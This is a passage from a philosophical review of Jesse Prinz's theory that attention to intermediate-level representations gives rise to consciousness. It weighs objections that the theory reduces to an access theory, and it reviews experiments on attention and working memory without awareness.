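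Carruthers and Prinz do disagree, however, about attention that does not lead to broadcast. Carruthers says attention is necessary but not sufficient for access consciousness, because a representation can be too faint or fragile for attention to boost it over the threshold for broadcasting. Prinz holds that attention to an intermediate-level representation is sufficient for experience. They also disagree about Sperling's letters. Carruthers says people experience the gist of the array and a few letters, and the others become conscious only if a cue directs attention to the fragile memory of them. On Prinz's theory, attention made all the letters conscious before the cue.

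Workspace theorists often use the word "available" too, which hides their disagreement with Prinz. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) said that what people experience as consciousness is "the global availability of information". Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, explains that information counts as part of the workspace when it is available to many different cognitive processes. For Dehaene, a content becomes available to reasoning, speech and other processes because the workspace has already taken it up, whereas Prinz requires only that it be available to working memory, the store that would take it up.

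Prinz therefore counts the unreported R in Sperling's array as conscious, because working memory could have encoded it. Dehaene does not, because he requires the next stage of processing, broadcast by the workspace, which the R never reached.

The size of that difference depends on whether signals about the R reach the front of the brain. If availability means that the signals arrive at working memory centres without being stored, Prinz and Dehaene disagree about whether arrival is enough for experience. If it means only that the signals could be sent there, they disagree about whether experience involves the front of the brain at all. Prinz's remarks about rival theories suggest that he has the second, larger disagreement in mind. He writes in his book that an adequate theory should confine consciousness to processes outside the systems behind our highest cognitive capacities, whereas a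 theory that put experience in the workspace would place it inside them.

Carruthers's main evidence does not settle this. In many experiments, researchers keep a faint or brief stimulus the same and compare the trials on which people see it with the trials on which they don't. Activity spreads widely through the brain when people see the stimulus and stays local when they don't. Carruthers adds that the difference appears even when people watch without responding, so it cannot be due to preparing a report. Prinz can reply that a person with only one thing to see will usually encode it in working memory, so the spread of activity might come from encoding, which often follows experience, rather than from what makes the stimulus conscious. To separate the two, an experimenter has to present more than working memory can hold, and the results then depend on whether people experience the details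 or only the gist.

Prinz would have a clearer disagreement with workspace theorists if he adopted the mechanism reading. Block regards the workspace theory as functionalist, and in *Theories of Consciousness* he points out that a silicon computer could have the architecture the theory describes. On the mechanism reading, Prinz's theory is not functionalist in this sense, because a system without the right process would lack experience however widely it made information available. On the role reading, both theories identify consciousness with a functional role and differ only over which role.

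Carruthers's account of working memory could remove even that difference. He argues that the attentional network behind conscious perception also keeps contents in working memory, by sustaining activity in the same mid-level sensory areas. Brain-imaging studies of working memory, he says, have always found activity there that relates to what people are remembering, and magnetic stimulation of those areas impairs their memory. If he is right, an R is encoded when attention sustains the sensory representation strongly enough for the workspace to broadcast it, without a copy being sent to a store at the front of the brain. Prinz's accessible and accessed states would then be the same representations, differing only in how sustained the attention to them is, and he would need to explain why the less sustained attention is enough for experience.

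## 2011 to 2019: whether the definition of attention is circular or too narrow

The argument that Prinz's theory collapses into a theory of access starts from his definition of attention as the process that makes information available to working memory. Many philosophers reject this definition. Some suspect that it presupposes a conscious subject, some that it counts too many things as attention, and others that it counts too few. Each objection gives Prinz a reason to change the definition, but only some of the changes would block the argument, and others would strengthen it.

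### Who exercises executive control?

Prinz grants that the claim that attention gives rise to consciousness sounds empty to some people, as if the two words meant nearly the same thing. He answers that they have separate definitions. Consciousness is a matter of what experiences are like, and a scientist can define attention without mentioning that, in terms of working memory and the "executive control" that working memory allows.

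Mole does not find the claim empty, but he asks what "executive control" means. He says a representation is conscious only in the sense that somebody is conscious of what it represents. If executive control is control by a conscious person, then on Prinz's theory a representation becomes conscious when some process makes it available to a conscious person. That would explain nothing, because the theory was meant to explain what it takes for someone to be conscious of what the representation represents.

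Prinz therefore needs an account of executive control that does not refer to the conscious person. Mole rejects one possible account, on which a representation contributes to executive control if it combines with a creature's beliefs and desires to determine what the creature does. The counterexample comes from Prinz's own book. A patient with neglect is shown pictures of two houses, one with flames coming out of its left-hand window. She cannot see any difference between the pictures, but she consistently prefers the house without flames. Her brain must represent the flames, and that representation must combine with her beliefs and desires, since someone indifferent to fire would have no reason to prefer either house. On the proposed account, the representation contributes to executive control, yet she is not conscious of the flames.

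Mole suggests that Prinz might exclude the case because the information does not help the patient to do anything directed at the flames themselves. But this would not exclude every patient. Declan Smithies's *Attention is Rational-Access Consciousness* describes a man with blindsight who turned his wrist to the right angle for putting a card through a tilted slot that he said he could not see, and his action was directed at the slot. Prinz offers no test of his own. He associates executive control with reporting and deliberation, but he also leaves open whether working memory makes octopuses and their relatives conscious, and octopuses don't seem to report or deliberate much.

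Mole does not think the objection defeats Prinz, because Prinz does not depend on the phrase "executive control". Prinz can fall back on his claim that working memory is one specific system in the brain. He does so when he discusses an experiment by David Soto and colleagues, whose subjects used information from a stimulus they reported not seeing. Prinz says that a different short-term store held that information.

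This way of avoiding circularity also weakens the collapse argument. If neuroscience identifies working memory, then the system's role in reasoning and report is a discovery about human brains and not part of Prinz's definition, so he would not be defining experience as access. But he would have to explain why availability to this system makes a state conscious when availability to another short-term store does not. He could answer that people reason and report with this system, but that brings executive control back into the explanation, along with the threats of circularity and collapse. If he gives no answer, he has found only a correlation between consciousness and a part of the brain.

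### Is consciousness simply availability?

On the modest reading of Prinz's claim about the intermediate level, consciousness is just availability to working memory, which most plainly makes his theory an access theory. Mole reaches this reading without relying on Block and considers it the more charitable one. On the ambitious reading, being intermediate is also part of what makes a state conscious.

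Prinz's text supports both the modest and the ambitious reading. He writes that if consciousness served theoretical reasoning instead of decisions about what to do, we might be conscious of more abstract representations. If that is a real possibility, a state could be conscious without being intermediate, as the modest reading allows. But Prinz needs the ambitious reading when he discusses GY, a blindsight patient who seems able to attend to objects of which he is not conscious. Prinz replies, in part, that GY's brain may not form intermediate-level representations of those objects. On the modest reading, this reply would be irrelevant, because attention alone should have made GY conscious of them. Mole treats the reply as a slip.

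Taylor (2015), in *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention*, considers beliefs that a person holds but is not thinking about, such as the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone who learned this years ago could use it at any moment, for instance to work out that a friend going to Canberra is going to Australia. The belief is therefore always available to working memory, but it would be absurd to say the person always attends to it.

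Taylor offers this as an objection to Prinz's account of attention. It also counts against the modest reading of his account of consciousness, which includes the claim that only intermediate-level representations are available to working memory. A belief about Canberra is not a perceptual representation. If it is available, and consciousness is simply availability, then people experience their geographical knowledge all day. Prinz can avoid this by adopting the ambitious reading, on which experience is access to perceptual representations that are tied to a point of view. The collapse argument then still succeeds, but its conclusion is narrower, since experience is only one kind of access.

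Prinz could also deny that the belief is available, on the grounds that the cells storing it are not firing in the gamma rhythm and that this rhythm is what makes information available. Taylor replies that this reverses the order of Prinz's argument. Prinz arrived at the gamma rhythm by defining attention as availability to working memory, looking for the brain areas that make information available, and asking which property enables them to do so. If stored beliefs are available without the rhythm, he loses his reason for identifying availability with the rhythm, and he cannot use that identification to dismiss the counterexample.

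Taylor's objection is a good one against someone who defines attention by what it does. But De Brigard and Prinz proposed to study attention as chemists study water. Having found that the water in rivers and rain is H₂O, chemists can refuse to call another clear liquid water, even if it fits the rough description they began with. Prinz could likewise dismiss the Canberra belief if he treats "available to working memory" as a rough description and the mechanism as what attention really is. So the objection gives him a reason to adopt the mechanism reading, on which experience is not by definition access.

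### What consciousness is and how brains produce it

Mole ends by doubting that Prinz is entitled to the word "is" in the modest reading. He compares the statement that digestion is the process that makes the nutritious part of food fit for the body to absorb with the statement that digestion happens when, and only when, enzymes from the pancreas act on food that the stomach has broken down. Only the first is an account of what digestion is, because the second describes how bodies like ours digest food, and a creature with different organs might do it differently. Prinz's "when and only when" claim could be of either sort.

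Prinz often seems to intend his theory as an identity claim. He states the full theory at the end of a chapter called "What Is Consciousness?", and he writes about finding the level of description at which to make identity claims. He also argues against the common view that creatures with very different brains could have the same conscious states. Actual creatures, he says, vary remarkably little in how they realise a given mental state, and intuitions about merely possible creatures depend on disputed theories. He would not need this argument if he only wanted to describe how human brains produce consciousness.

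Mole rejects the identity because Prinz calls the link between the gamma rhythm and attended intermediate-level representations "neither metaphysically nor nomologically necessary". The link could fail even in a world with our laws of nature, and Prinz claims only that it holds in circumstances close to the actual ones. Mole takes a link of this kind to be explanatory, not an identity. If duct tape is holding a chair together, the tape explains why the chair is stable, because the chair would fall apart without it. But plenty of chairs are stable without tape, so being stable is not the same thing as being taped.

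If Mole is right, the collapse argument fails because it lacks the identity it needs. Prinz would have described a process by which human brains produce experience, and even if that process also gives people access, it would not follow that experience is access. But Prinz would then not disagree with Block about what experience is. Block thinks some biological process realises experience, and he could treat Prinz's theory as one more proposal about which process it is.

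However, the sentence about the gamma rhythm supports less than Mole takes from it. It is about how the rhythm is linked to attended intermediate-level representations, and does not specify how those representations are related to consciousness. Prinz could hold that being conscious just is being an attended intermediate-level representation, and that human brains happen to use a gamma rhythm to achieve this, as human bodies happen to use pancreatic enzymes for digestion. The identity would then be strict even though the mechanism is contingent, and the collapse argument depends on the identity.

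### Selection for action

Wayne Wu objects that Prinz's definition leaves out some cases of attention. His *What is Attention?*, on The Brains Blog, defends the idea that attending to something is selecting it for action, which he credits to Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann's work in the 1980s. He argues from how scientists run experiments. They ask people to find a target among distractors, respond to something at a cued location, or follow a few moving objects among many, and they conclude that subjects who succeed attended to the target. In doing so, they assume that anyone who selects an item in order to perform a task attends to it.

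Wu adds the more contentious claim that all attention is selection for action. He defines "action" very broadly, to include thinking and simple behaviour. For example, a loud bang that seizes your attention also makes you turn towards it, which counts as action. When a reader asked about a surgical patient who is paralysed but awake and cannot ignore the pain, Wu replied that the pain is driving the patient's thoughts.

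Wu finds Prinz's requirement "unduly restrictive", because attention can guide action without working memory, as when someone tracks a single object. The example does not refute Prinz, who requires only that information be available to working memory. A child watching a balloon may not be storing anything about it, but she could presumably keep its colour or position in mind if it disappeared behind a tree. Wu needs a case in which the information someone selects for action is unavailable to working memory.

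Smithies describes some candidates. A patient known as D.F. cannot report the orientation of a slot or show it with a gesture, but she can post a card through it. In an experiment by Bruce Bridgeman, people did not notice a target move while their eyes were making a rapid jump, but they still pointed to its new position. By Wu's definition, D.F. seems to be attending to the orientation of the slot and Bridgeman's subjects to the movement. Wu can accept this because he thinks people can attend unconsciously. Prinz would have to say that no attention was involved, or that the information was available to working memory.

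If Wu's definition is right, attending to something isn't enough to make a person conscious of it, and the collapse argument fails at its starting point. But if someone adopted the definition and still held, with Prinz, that people are conscious of exactly what they attend to, experience would consist in a content's being selected for thought, speech or behaviour. This would be a more direct version of the collapse, with no mention of working memory.

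In reply to readers of The Brains Blog, Wu also questions the mechanism reading. He says that if neuroscientists found one mechanism at work in every attention task, we might identify attention with it. He would be surprised if they did, because attention affects neurons in such varied ways. Some neurons fire more strongly, some respond to a different part of the scene, and some gain an advantage in competition with others. He therefore prefers to define attention by its role. This is a problem for Prinz, because Taylor's objection gives him a reason to define attention by a mechanism, and Wu doubts that a single mechanism exists.

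Taylor extends his own objection to Wu. A shopper who reaches for a can of soup is guided by the belief that he can open it at home, but he isn't paying attention to the can-opener. Taylor concludes that "attention" is a word like "game", which covers many activities that resemble one another without sharing an essence. If so, "consciousness is attention" cannot be a true identity until Prinz says which of these activities he means.

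### Access to reasons

Smithies defines attention in terms that sound much like Prinz's, as whatever gives a person full access to information for guiding her thoughts and actions rationally. Yet he concludes that people can be conscious of things they aren't attending to, though they can never attend to something without being conscious of it.

Smithies's argument depends on distinguishing causal from rational access. Information is causally accessible if it can influence what a person does. It is rationally accessible if the person has it as a reason that could justify a belief or an action. The man who turned his wrist to fit the slot had agreed to try only after being encouraged several times, and said that he was moving by chance. Information about the slot guided his hand but gave him no reason to turn his wrist one way rather than another. Smithies says the same of Block's imaginary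 superblindsight patient, in whom such information produces beliefs without prompting. The patient may feel confident in these beliefs, but that feeling does not justify them.

This distinction supplies what Mole thought was missing in the burning house case. The flames influence the patient's choice, but they are not a reason she has for making it, so the choice is not a case of executive control by the flames. Prinz cannot use this answer, however, because it would make his theory circular. Smithies holds that a belief or an action is rational only if the person can introspect its basis, and that only conscious information can be fully accessible in the rational sense. If executive control is rational control of this kind, then Prinz has explained consciousness in terms of working memory, working memory in terms of rational control, and rational control in terms of consciousness. Smithies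 avoids the circle because he takes attention to be one form of consciousness and does not use it to explain consciousness.

Smithies appeals partly to memory to show that people experience things they don't attend to. Someone looking for a lost cufflink may remember seeing it in a drawer, and may remember what it was like to see it, although it did not catch his attention at the time. This is modest evidence, because he may have given the cufflink a little attention, or his memory may have filled in its appearance afterwards.

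Smithies also considers why people miss things in plain view. In a 1991 study, pilots in a flight simulator failed to react to another aircraft blocking the runway just before they landed. It is hard to believe that they saw it and at once forgot it, or that they saw something but didn't recognise it as an aircraft, since any large object on a runway should alarm a pilot. Prinz would say that they did not experience it. Smithies replies that we need only suppose that they could not access information about the aircraft, whether or not they experienced it. This explanation is more cautious, and it removes some of Prinz's support. But it is not evidence that the pilots experienced the aircraft, and it would be strange if they had experienced it and still not reacted.

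On this account, the collapse argument is right that attending to something gives a person access to it. But it is wrong about experience, which extends further than attention and so cannot consist in that access. Smithies agrees with Block here, although he ties access to experience more closely, because he thinks nobody could have full rational access without being conscious.

In *Is Attention Both Necessary and Sufficient for Consciousness?*, Kaldas (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from a definition that mentions working memory. He defines Executive Attention as a set of strategies that the executive part of working memory uses to structure cognition for further processing. He argues that at the centre of gaze people see far more detail than they can attend to with Executive Attention. Prinz need not disagree, because he defines attention as availability to working memory rather than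 as something working memory does. Kaldas admits that his claim is hard to confirm, because people can report what they see only by using Executive Attention.

### Why Block gave up poise

The meaning of "access" has also changed. In 1995 Block called a state access conscious if its content was poised for use in reasoning, action and speech. He soon gave up this definition because of what Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, calls the modal objection, so named because it concerns what a state could do rather than what it is doing.

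The objection comes from Tyler Burge's example of picturing a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind is also at work on philosophy. He could turn to the philosophical thoughts whenever he liked, and his reasoning may already be able to draw on them freely, but they can remain unconscious until he turns to them. If the example is possible, being poised for use is not enough to make a state conscious in any sense, so access consciousness cannot consist in being poised.

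Anthony Atkinson and Martin Davies raised a milder version. When something has a disposition, we can ask what gives it that disposition. They thought the natural answer for a pain is that it is poised to control what a person says and does because it is phenomenally conscious. On this view, what Block calls phenomenal consciousness is the ground of the disposition he calls access consciousness, and confusing the two is an understandable mistake.

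In 1997 Block replaced poise with global broadcast, so that a state is access conscious if its content has been broadcast for free use in controlling thought and action. Stoljar doubts that this helps, because content broadcast *for free use* is still content that other systems could use, and Burge's philosophical thoughts might meet that condition while he is picturing Salisbury. Block might require that some system actually be using the content. But the solution to a problem sometimes comes to a person after weeks, which suggests that unconscious thoughts are also in use.

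Stoljar keeps the requirement that an access conscious state be poised, and adds a requirement of attention. If you see a Tintin book lying on the floor, you are disposed to pick it up if you want it and to say that it is there if someone asks. You are poised only when you are on the verge of doing these things. Attending to the book makes you more likely to do them, and with enough attention you become poised. So for Stoljar, a state is access conscious if, and only if, it is poised for use in the rational control of thought and action, the person attends to its content, and it is poised *because* she attends to it. Burge's philosophical thoughts are not access conscious on this definition because he is not attending to them.

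He thinks attention alone would not be enough. A person may give the book so little attention that she only realises afterwards that she saw it. And if attending to a state does make it access conscious, the natural explanation is that attending makes it poised.

Stoljar notes that Prinz is concerned with phenomenal consciousness, not access consciousness. Still, his condition and Stoljar's are very alike, since each requires a content that attention has made ready for use. Whether Prinz's conscious states meet Stoljar's condition depends on how we read Prinz, because Stoljar needs attention to *explain* why a content is poised. On the role reading, attention cannot explain this, because attention just is the process of making a content available. Saying that a content is available because the person attends to it would be like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it is a sleeping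 pill. On the mechanism reading, attention can explain it, since synchronised firing would explain why working memory can take up the content.

On the mechanism reading, therefore, Prinz's conscious states would normally be access conscious, but experience would be the neural process that makes a content ready for use, not a form of access. This reading is close to Atkinson and Davies's suggestion that phenomenal consciousness is the ground of access, but it adds a hypothesis about what the ground is.

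The fit is not exact, because Stoljar uses "attention" for something a person does, not a process in the visual cortex. He also rejects an argument that would help Prinz. Some philosophers reason that if there is something it is like *for me* to see the book, then my seeing it must be accessible to me. Stoljar replies that "for me" means only that seeing the book affects how I feel or how things seem to me. He expects phenomenal and access consciousness to occur together normally in creatures like us, but not always.

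### Dropping the word "attention"

Prinz has said that critics who dislike his analysis of attention may drop the word, although he thinks doing so would not help them. If they do, his claim refers only to availability to working memory, and complaints that it misdescribes attention no longer apply.

The collapse argument survives without any claim about attention. It needs only the claim about availability and the fact that people use working memory to reason, report and plan. By conceding the word "attention", Prinz answers the critics who say he is wrong about attention but becomes more exposed to those who say he has explained access.

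Prinz would also have to reconsider his evidence. Experiments on inattentional blindness distract people with a task, so they concern attention in the ordinary sense. They bear on the revised theory only if the object people missed was unavailable to working memory, rather than available but not encoded. Prinz could assume this when he defined attention as availability, but he would have to argue for it if he stopped calling availability "attention".

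Clarke, in *The Conscious Brain by Jesse J. Prinz*, finds availability an odd choice for a philosopher who wants a scientific theory, because it is hard to see how a scientist could verify it. He adds that on Prinz's view a person might be conscious of a red blob without being aware of it or having any means of reporting it. The claim about reporting goes too far, since a person whose working memory could take up the blob does have a means of reporting it. But Clarke is right that availability is hard to test. To find out whether a content was available, an experimenter has to ask about it or cue it, and working memory then takes it up.

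Even without the word "attention", Prinz would have to choose between the role, which is a content's availability to working memory, and the mechanism, which is the process that makes the content available. He could still say that experience is the process, whatever we call it.

Even if a critic can establish the role reading, whether Prinz's theory is an access theory depends on how the critic defines access. For example, the subject never encoded the letter R in Sperling's array, but Prinz holds that the subject attended to it, and he counts it as conscious.

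| What access requires | Did the subject have access to the R? | Is Prinz's theory, on the role reading, a theory of access? |
|---|---|---|
| Being poised for use (Block in 1995) | yes, if being available through working memory is close enough | yes, for perceptual contents |
| Being poised because the person attends (Stoljar) | yes, if she attended to it enough to be poised | no, because the attention cannot explain the poise |
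| Being broadcast (Block from 1997) | no | no, because people experience more than they access |
| Being accessible as a reason (Smithies) | not until a cue draws her attention to it | no, because this kind of access already presupposes consciousness |

Prinz's theory was therefore much closer to an access theory by Block's 1995 definition than by the one Block adopted in 1997. In 2007 Block classed Prinz with those who make access part of experience. By then Block was using broadcast as his model of access, and Prinz does not require broadcast. The classification makes sense only if potential access counts too, which is closer to the notion of poise that Block had given up.

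## 2011 to 2026: attention and working memory without awareness

Prinz's theory makes a claim that psychologists can test. If an intermediate-level state is conscious whenever attention makes it available to working memory, nobody should be able to attend to an object, or hold what they saw of it in working memory, without experiencing it. Several groups say they have found people doing one or the other. Prinz has an answer in each case, but his answers depend on what he takes attention and working memory to be, so they bear on whether he has explained experience as a kind of access.

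### Attending to unseen things

The first evidence came from GY, the blindsight patient. Robert Kentridge and his colleagues asked him to indicate whether a target had appeared somewhere in his blind field. On some trials, a cue appeared in the blind field just before the target, either at the target's location or elsewhere. GY was faster and made fewer errors when the cue was accurate, and the researchers concluded that he was attending within a region where he saw nothing. According to *Attention to Unseen Objects* (2013), this seemed in 2008 to be the clearest case of attention without consciousness.

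Brain damage can change vision in ways that nobody fully understands, so Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood (2008), in *Attended but unseen*, looked for the same effect in healthy people. They flashed coloured discs and followed each with a coloured ring, which stopped people from seeing the disc without covering the place where it had been. People judged the ring's colour faster when the unseen disc had the same colour than when it had a different one. The size of this effect depended on where an arrow had directed their attention beforehand. The discs stayed invisible even when people attended to their location.

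Yi Jiang and colleagues went further in 2006 by using an unseen picture itself to attract attention. They showed one eye a nude on one side and a scrambled picture on the other, and showed the other eye high-contrast scrambled patterns on both sides, which suppressed both pictures. Subjects did not see the nude, but it affected how well they detected a target that then appeared in the same place. The effect depended on the subject's gender and sexual orientation.

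De Brigard and Prinz reply that psychologists call two different things attention. One is attention to a region of space. The other is the modulation of a perceptual representation of something, such as a colour, a shape or a moving object, and they say only this makes anything conscious. Normally, a person first attends to a place. If something visible is there, the brain then represents it and attention modulates that representation. This second stage fails in GY because without a primary visual cortex he cannot form a good representation of the target. The cue could still help him by making cells that respond to that place easier to trigger, recruiting more cells to cover it, or preparing him to respond to whatever appears there.

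De Brigard and Prinz say much the same about the discs, and add that the ring probably works by drawing attention away from the disc. They regard Jiang's study as the stronger challenge because no cue indicated the location in advance. They reply that the nude attracted attention to its location, but that attention did not modulate the representation of the nude itself. They cite Fang Fang and Sheng He's finding that suppressed objects increase activity in the dorsal stream, a visual pathway concerned with space, but not in the ventral stream, which identifies objects.

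The reply is convincing for GY, because his injury gives an independent reason to think that he lacked the right kind of representation. It is less convincing for the discs. The arrow strengthened the influence of a disc's *colour* on a later judgement about colour, so attention affected what the brain did with a particular content, and most neuroscientists would call that modulation. De Brigard and Prinz can say that the cells merely fired more readily, but then they need to distinguish firing more from being modulated. They suggest that an attended representation "fires in a distinctive way", so their reply then relies on the mechanism of attention. If attention were only the function of making information available to working memory, they would have to show that the disc's colour was unavailable, and nothing in the experiment shows that.

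Jiang's result raises a further difficulty because the effect differed with the sex of the nude, so the brain must have processed the picture as a body of a certain kind before attention moved. De Brigard and Prinz hold that when a red dot pops out among blue ones, competition in the visual system both attracts attention and synchronises the cells that represent the winner. On this account, the nude would have to win the competition without the cells that represent it synchronising. The mask might prevent the synchrony, but someone would need to measure whether it does.

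Later work has made the reply slightly harder to defend. *Neural Correlates of Visuospatial Attention to Unseen Stimuli in Hemianopic Patients* describes people who had lost half of their visual field. The researchers tracked the response to a flickering stimulus by measuring brain activity that followed its rhythm. When patients attended to the blind side, the response to a stimulus there grew stronger over the back of the head, though the increase was smaller than in healthy people. So attention can alter the processing of an unseen stimulus as well as readiness for one. But electrodes on the scalp cannot show whether the activity represented an object or belonged to the intermediate level.

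Stenson (2012) tried to fill that gap in a master's thesis, *A Test of Prinz's Air Theory*. Participants attended to different features of words that they did not consciously perceive. Their behaviour and electrical brain activity both suggested that they processed the words according to the task they had in mind, and the words also changed activity that Stenson assigns to the intermediate level. Stenson, who was studying emotion, concludes that attended intermediate-level representations are not sufficient for conscious emotion. The result does not refute the whole theory, because the words could have changed intermediate-level activity, and attention could have changed how the brain processed the words, without attention modulating that activity.

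Prinz could also question whether blindsight patients are as blind as they say. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) replicated the usual findings with a patient, GR, but a third experiment gave evidence that GR was relying on severely degraded conscious vision. If GY has similarly degraded vision, he is not an example of attention without consciousness. This answer would not help with the masked discs unless healthy people also fail to report faint experiences, but Prinz relies on their reports of seeing nothing when he argues from inattentional blindness.

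### Remembering an unseen tilt

In 2011 the challenge moved from attention to working memory itself. Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto (2011), in *Working memory without consciousness*, observed that the leading theories all assumed working memory operates on conscious information. In four experiments they flashed a Gabor patch (a small, blurred set of stripes), masked it so that people would not see it, and asked people to remember its tilt. Up to five seconds later a clearly visible patch appeared, and people said which way it was tilted relative to the first. They also rated their awareness of the first patch from 1 (none) to 4. Soto and colleagues analysed only the trials rated 1 and found that people still did better than chance. Gambarota, Luria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Unconscious*, put accuracy in such trials at about 58 per cent, where guessing would give 50. If people either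 know the answer or guess on each trial, 58 per cent means they know it on about one trial in six.

As Mole says, the result would refute Prinz's theory if Soto and colleagues interpreted it correctly. Prinz replies that the tilt was held in fragile visual short-term memory and never entered working memory. This fragile store, which Sligte's group had described, is larger than working memory but more easily overwritten. Sligte and colleagues had reported in 2011 that magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobes, affects the two stores differently. Prinz's reply relies on his claim that "working memory" refers to one specific system and not to every short-term store.

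Prinz gives a similar answer to an earlier experiment by Ran Hassin and colleagues. As *Working Memory and Consciousness* (Persuh, LaRock and Berger, 2018) describes it, people pressed a button to say whether each of a rapid series of discs was filled. Some series followed a pattern, and people responded faster to those even though they could not report the pattern. Prinz suggests that such complex material exceeds the capacity of working memory and so must be held in the fragile store. Peter Carruthers replies more simply that the discs were in plain view, so the study shows at most that people did not consciously work out the pattern. Persuh and colleagues accept this point and distinguish whether working memory can *operate* unconsciously from whether it can hold information that people never consciously perceived. Only Soto's experiment addresses the second question.

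The appeal to fragile memory does not show that the tilt was inaccessible to working memory. Prinz's theory requires only that working memory could encode a state, not that it has. Placing the tilt in a fragile store shows only that it was not *accessed*, in the terms he used in 2007. In the Landman and Sligte arrays, a late cue allowed people to move an item from that store into working memory, which is how researchers discovered the store. Its contents are therefore accessible, and Prinz holds that an accessible state of the right level is conscious.

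Prinz has two ways to close the gap. He can say that a masked patch leaves a trace too weak for working memory to take up, or that the tilt influenced people's answers without passing through working memory. The second is difficult because, according to Mole, Prinz does not deny that the answers were deliberate judgements under executive control. People compared a remembered tilt with a visible one because an experimenter had asked them to, and psychologists assign that kind of task to working memory. The first is more promising, but it implies that the trace should be useless for any task that needs working memory.

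The mask is also a problem for Prinz. New rectangles in the same positions erased the fragile store in Sligte's experiments. In Soto's experiment, a mask immediately followed the patch, which should disrupt a fragile store more than a sturdier one. Prinz could reply that visual noise resembles a striped patch less than one rectangle resembles another, so it may overwrite less, but naming the store does not settle the question.

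*Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition* reports an exchange over whether people in the rectangle experiments might hold the uncued items in unconscious working memory, which would remove the need for overflow. Block answers that unconscious working memory seems too weak for that, since Soto's subjects had a much easier task than people in the rectangle experiments and still did far worse. The comparison also helps Prinz. If both results come from a fragile store, the trace of a visible display is much richer than the trace of a masked one, and Prinz can say that only the richer trace began with attention making a representation fully available.

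### What would count against the theory

David Barrett's *Consciousness, Attention, and Working Memory* attributes two premises to Prinz, one linking consciousness to attention and the other linking attention to working memory. Prinz concludes that states are conscious when and only when they become available to working memory. Barrett argues that there is strong empirical reason to doubt both premises and the conclusion. He finds the defences that Prinz has offered inadequate, along with some that Prinz has not.

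Evidence against the premises would remove Prinz's support for the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Kentridge's work with discs, for example, could show that people attend without experience without settling whether the colour of the discs was available to working memory. Barrett needs a direct case against the conclusion, and unconscious working memory is the obvious place to look for one. The link between attention and working memory is the hardest to challenge with experiments, because it is part of Prinz's definition of attention.

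A critic may suspect that nothing could refute Prinz's theory. Prinz explains attention without experience by saying that people attended only to a place, and memory without experience by saying that they used a store other than working memory. These answers are legitimate if he has reasons for them besides the absence of experience. He has such reasons for GY, but for Soto's patch he has evidence that two stores exist and much less evidence that people held the patch's tilt in the fragile one.

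De Brigard and Prinz say that to show attention is not sufficient for consciousness, someone has to find a case in which attention modulates the representation of an object and the person does not experience the object. That is a fair test only if researchers can recognise modulation without asking what the person experienced. Prinz's hypothesis that attended cells in intermediate visual areas fire in a gamma rhythm offers a way to do this. If those cells fired in that way for a masked disc while people reported at that moment that they saw no disc, the mechanism version of his theory would be wrong.

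A test for working memory would also have to start with criteria that do not mention consciousness, and psychologists already have several. Working memory holds about four simple items, its contents survive new stimuli in the same place, and a sustained electrical signal accompanies them. An unseen item that met all these criteria would be in working memory by any ordinary standard. If Prinz then dropped a criterion because the item was unseen, he would make the link between working memory and consciousness true by definition, which is the fault that De Brigard and Prinz found in earlier definitions of attention.

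### Nineteen laboratories

For years it was unclear whether working memory without awareness was a real effect. Timo Stein and colleagues argued that researchers must show that people cannot detect the masked patch at all, because someone who says "I saw nothing" may have seen a little. Soto and Silvanto (2016) replied in *Is conscious awareness needed for all working memory processes?* that some existing work met this standard. Persuh and colleagues reviewed the field in 2018 and concluded that the evidence did not yet support an unconscious store, although they saw no good theoretical reason for working memory to accept only conscious information.

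Vadillo, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*, have since run by far the largest test. Nineteen laboratories tested 531 people, each on 720 trials over two sessions, with a two-second delay. The study was a Registered Report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. When a patch had appeared but people said they had not seen it, their accuracy was 55 per cent.

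People who were better at detecting whether a patch was there also tended to remember its tilt better (the correlation was 0.228), as one would expect if some "unseen" patches were faintly visible. Vadillo and colleagues therefore estimated how accurately someone who could not detect the patch at all would remember its tilt. The estimate was 52.1 per cent, a small but statistically significant margin above chance. By the same calculation as before, such a person would know the answer about one time in 24.

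If a test measures people's detection ability unreliably, the apparent relation between detection and memory comes out too flat, and the estimate for someone with no detection ability comes out too high. Vadillo and colleagues report that their measures were highly reliable, which addresses much of this concern. FORRT's *Working memory without consciousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the outcome as "mixed". That seems fair, since the effect is probably real and certainly small.

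Doubts remain about what "unseen" means. The preprint *Unmasking Unconscious Working Memory using a Bias-Free Face Ensemble Paradigm* argues that no definitive evidence confirms or refutes unconscious working memory, and attributes this to the different standards people apply when they say whether they saw something. It proposes having people choose between two intervals, to keep these differences from affecting the results.

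Some results are much larger than Soto's. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, a square flashed in one of 20 positions before a mask, and people had to report its position after a delay of up to four seconds. In one experiment, they picked the exact position on 25.6 per cent of the trials on which they said they had seen nothing, where chance is 5 per cent. In *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019) asked 38 people to remember two positions and their order for two and a half seconds, and report that people can do this too without seeing the squares. Dehaene's involvement is notable because his own theory ties working memory closely to consciousness.

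The same experiment with 20 positions gives Prinz some support. People had to keep either one digit or five in mind while they did the task. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* reports that their performance on unseen squares held up under the heavier load. If digits and unseen positions competed for one limited store, five digits should have made performance worse, so the positions may have been in a different store, as Prinz says. But the test was too weak to show this. Psychologists have long thought that working memory keeps verbal and spatial material apart, and even five digits were easy, since people recalled them correctly on almost 90 per cent of trials.

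Gambarota and colleagues looked for an electrical sign of working memory for things people said they had not seen. When people remember something from one side of a display, a sustained negative voltage appears over the opposite side of the back of the head. It grows with the number of items remembered, levels off at three or four, which is about the limit of working memory, and is larger when people go on to answer correctly. The researchers asked 24 people to remember the tilt of a masked patch for 0.9 seconds. People did better than chance on patches whose tilt they said they had not seen, and in those trials the signal was larger before correct answers than before wrong ones.

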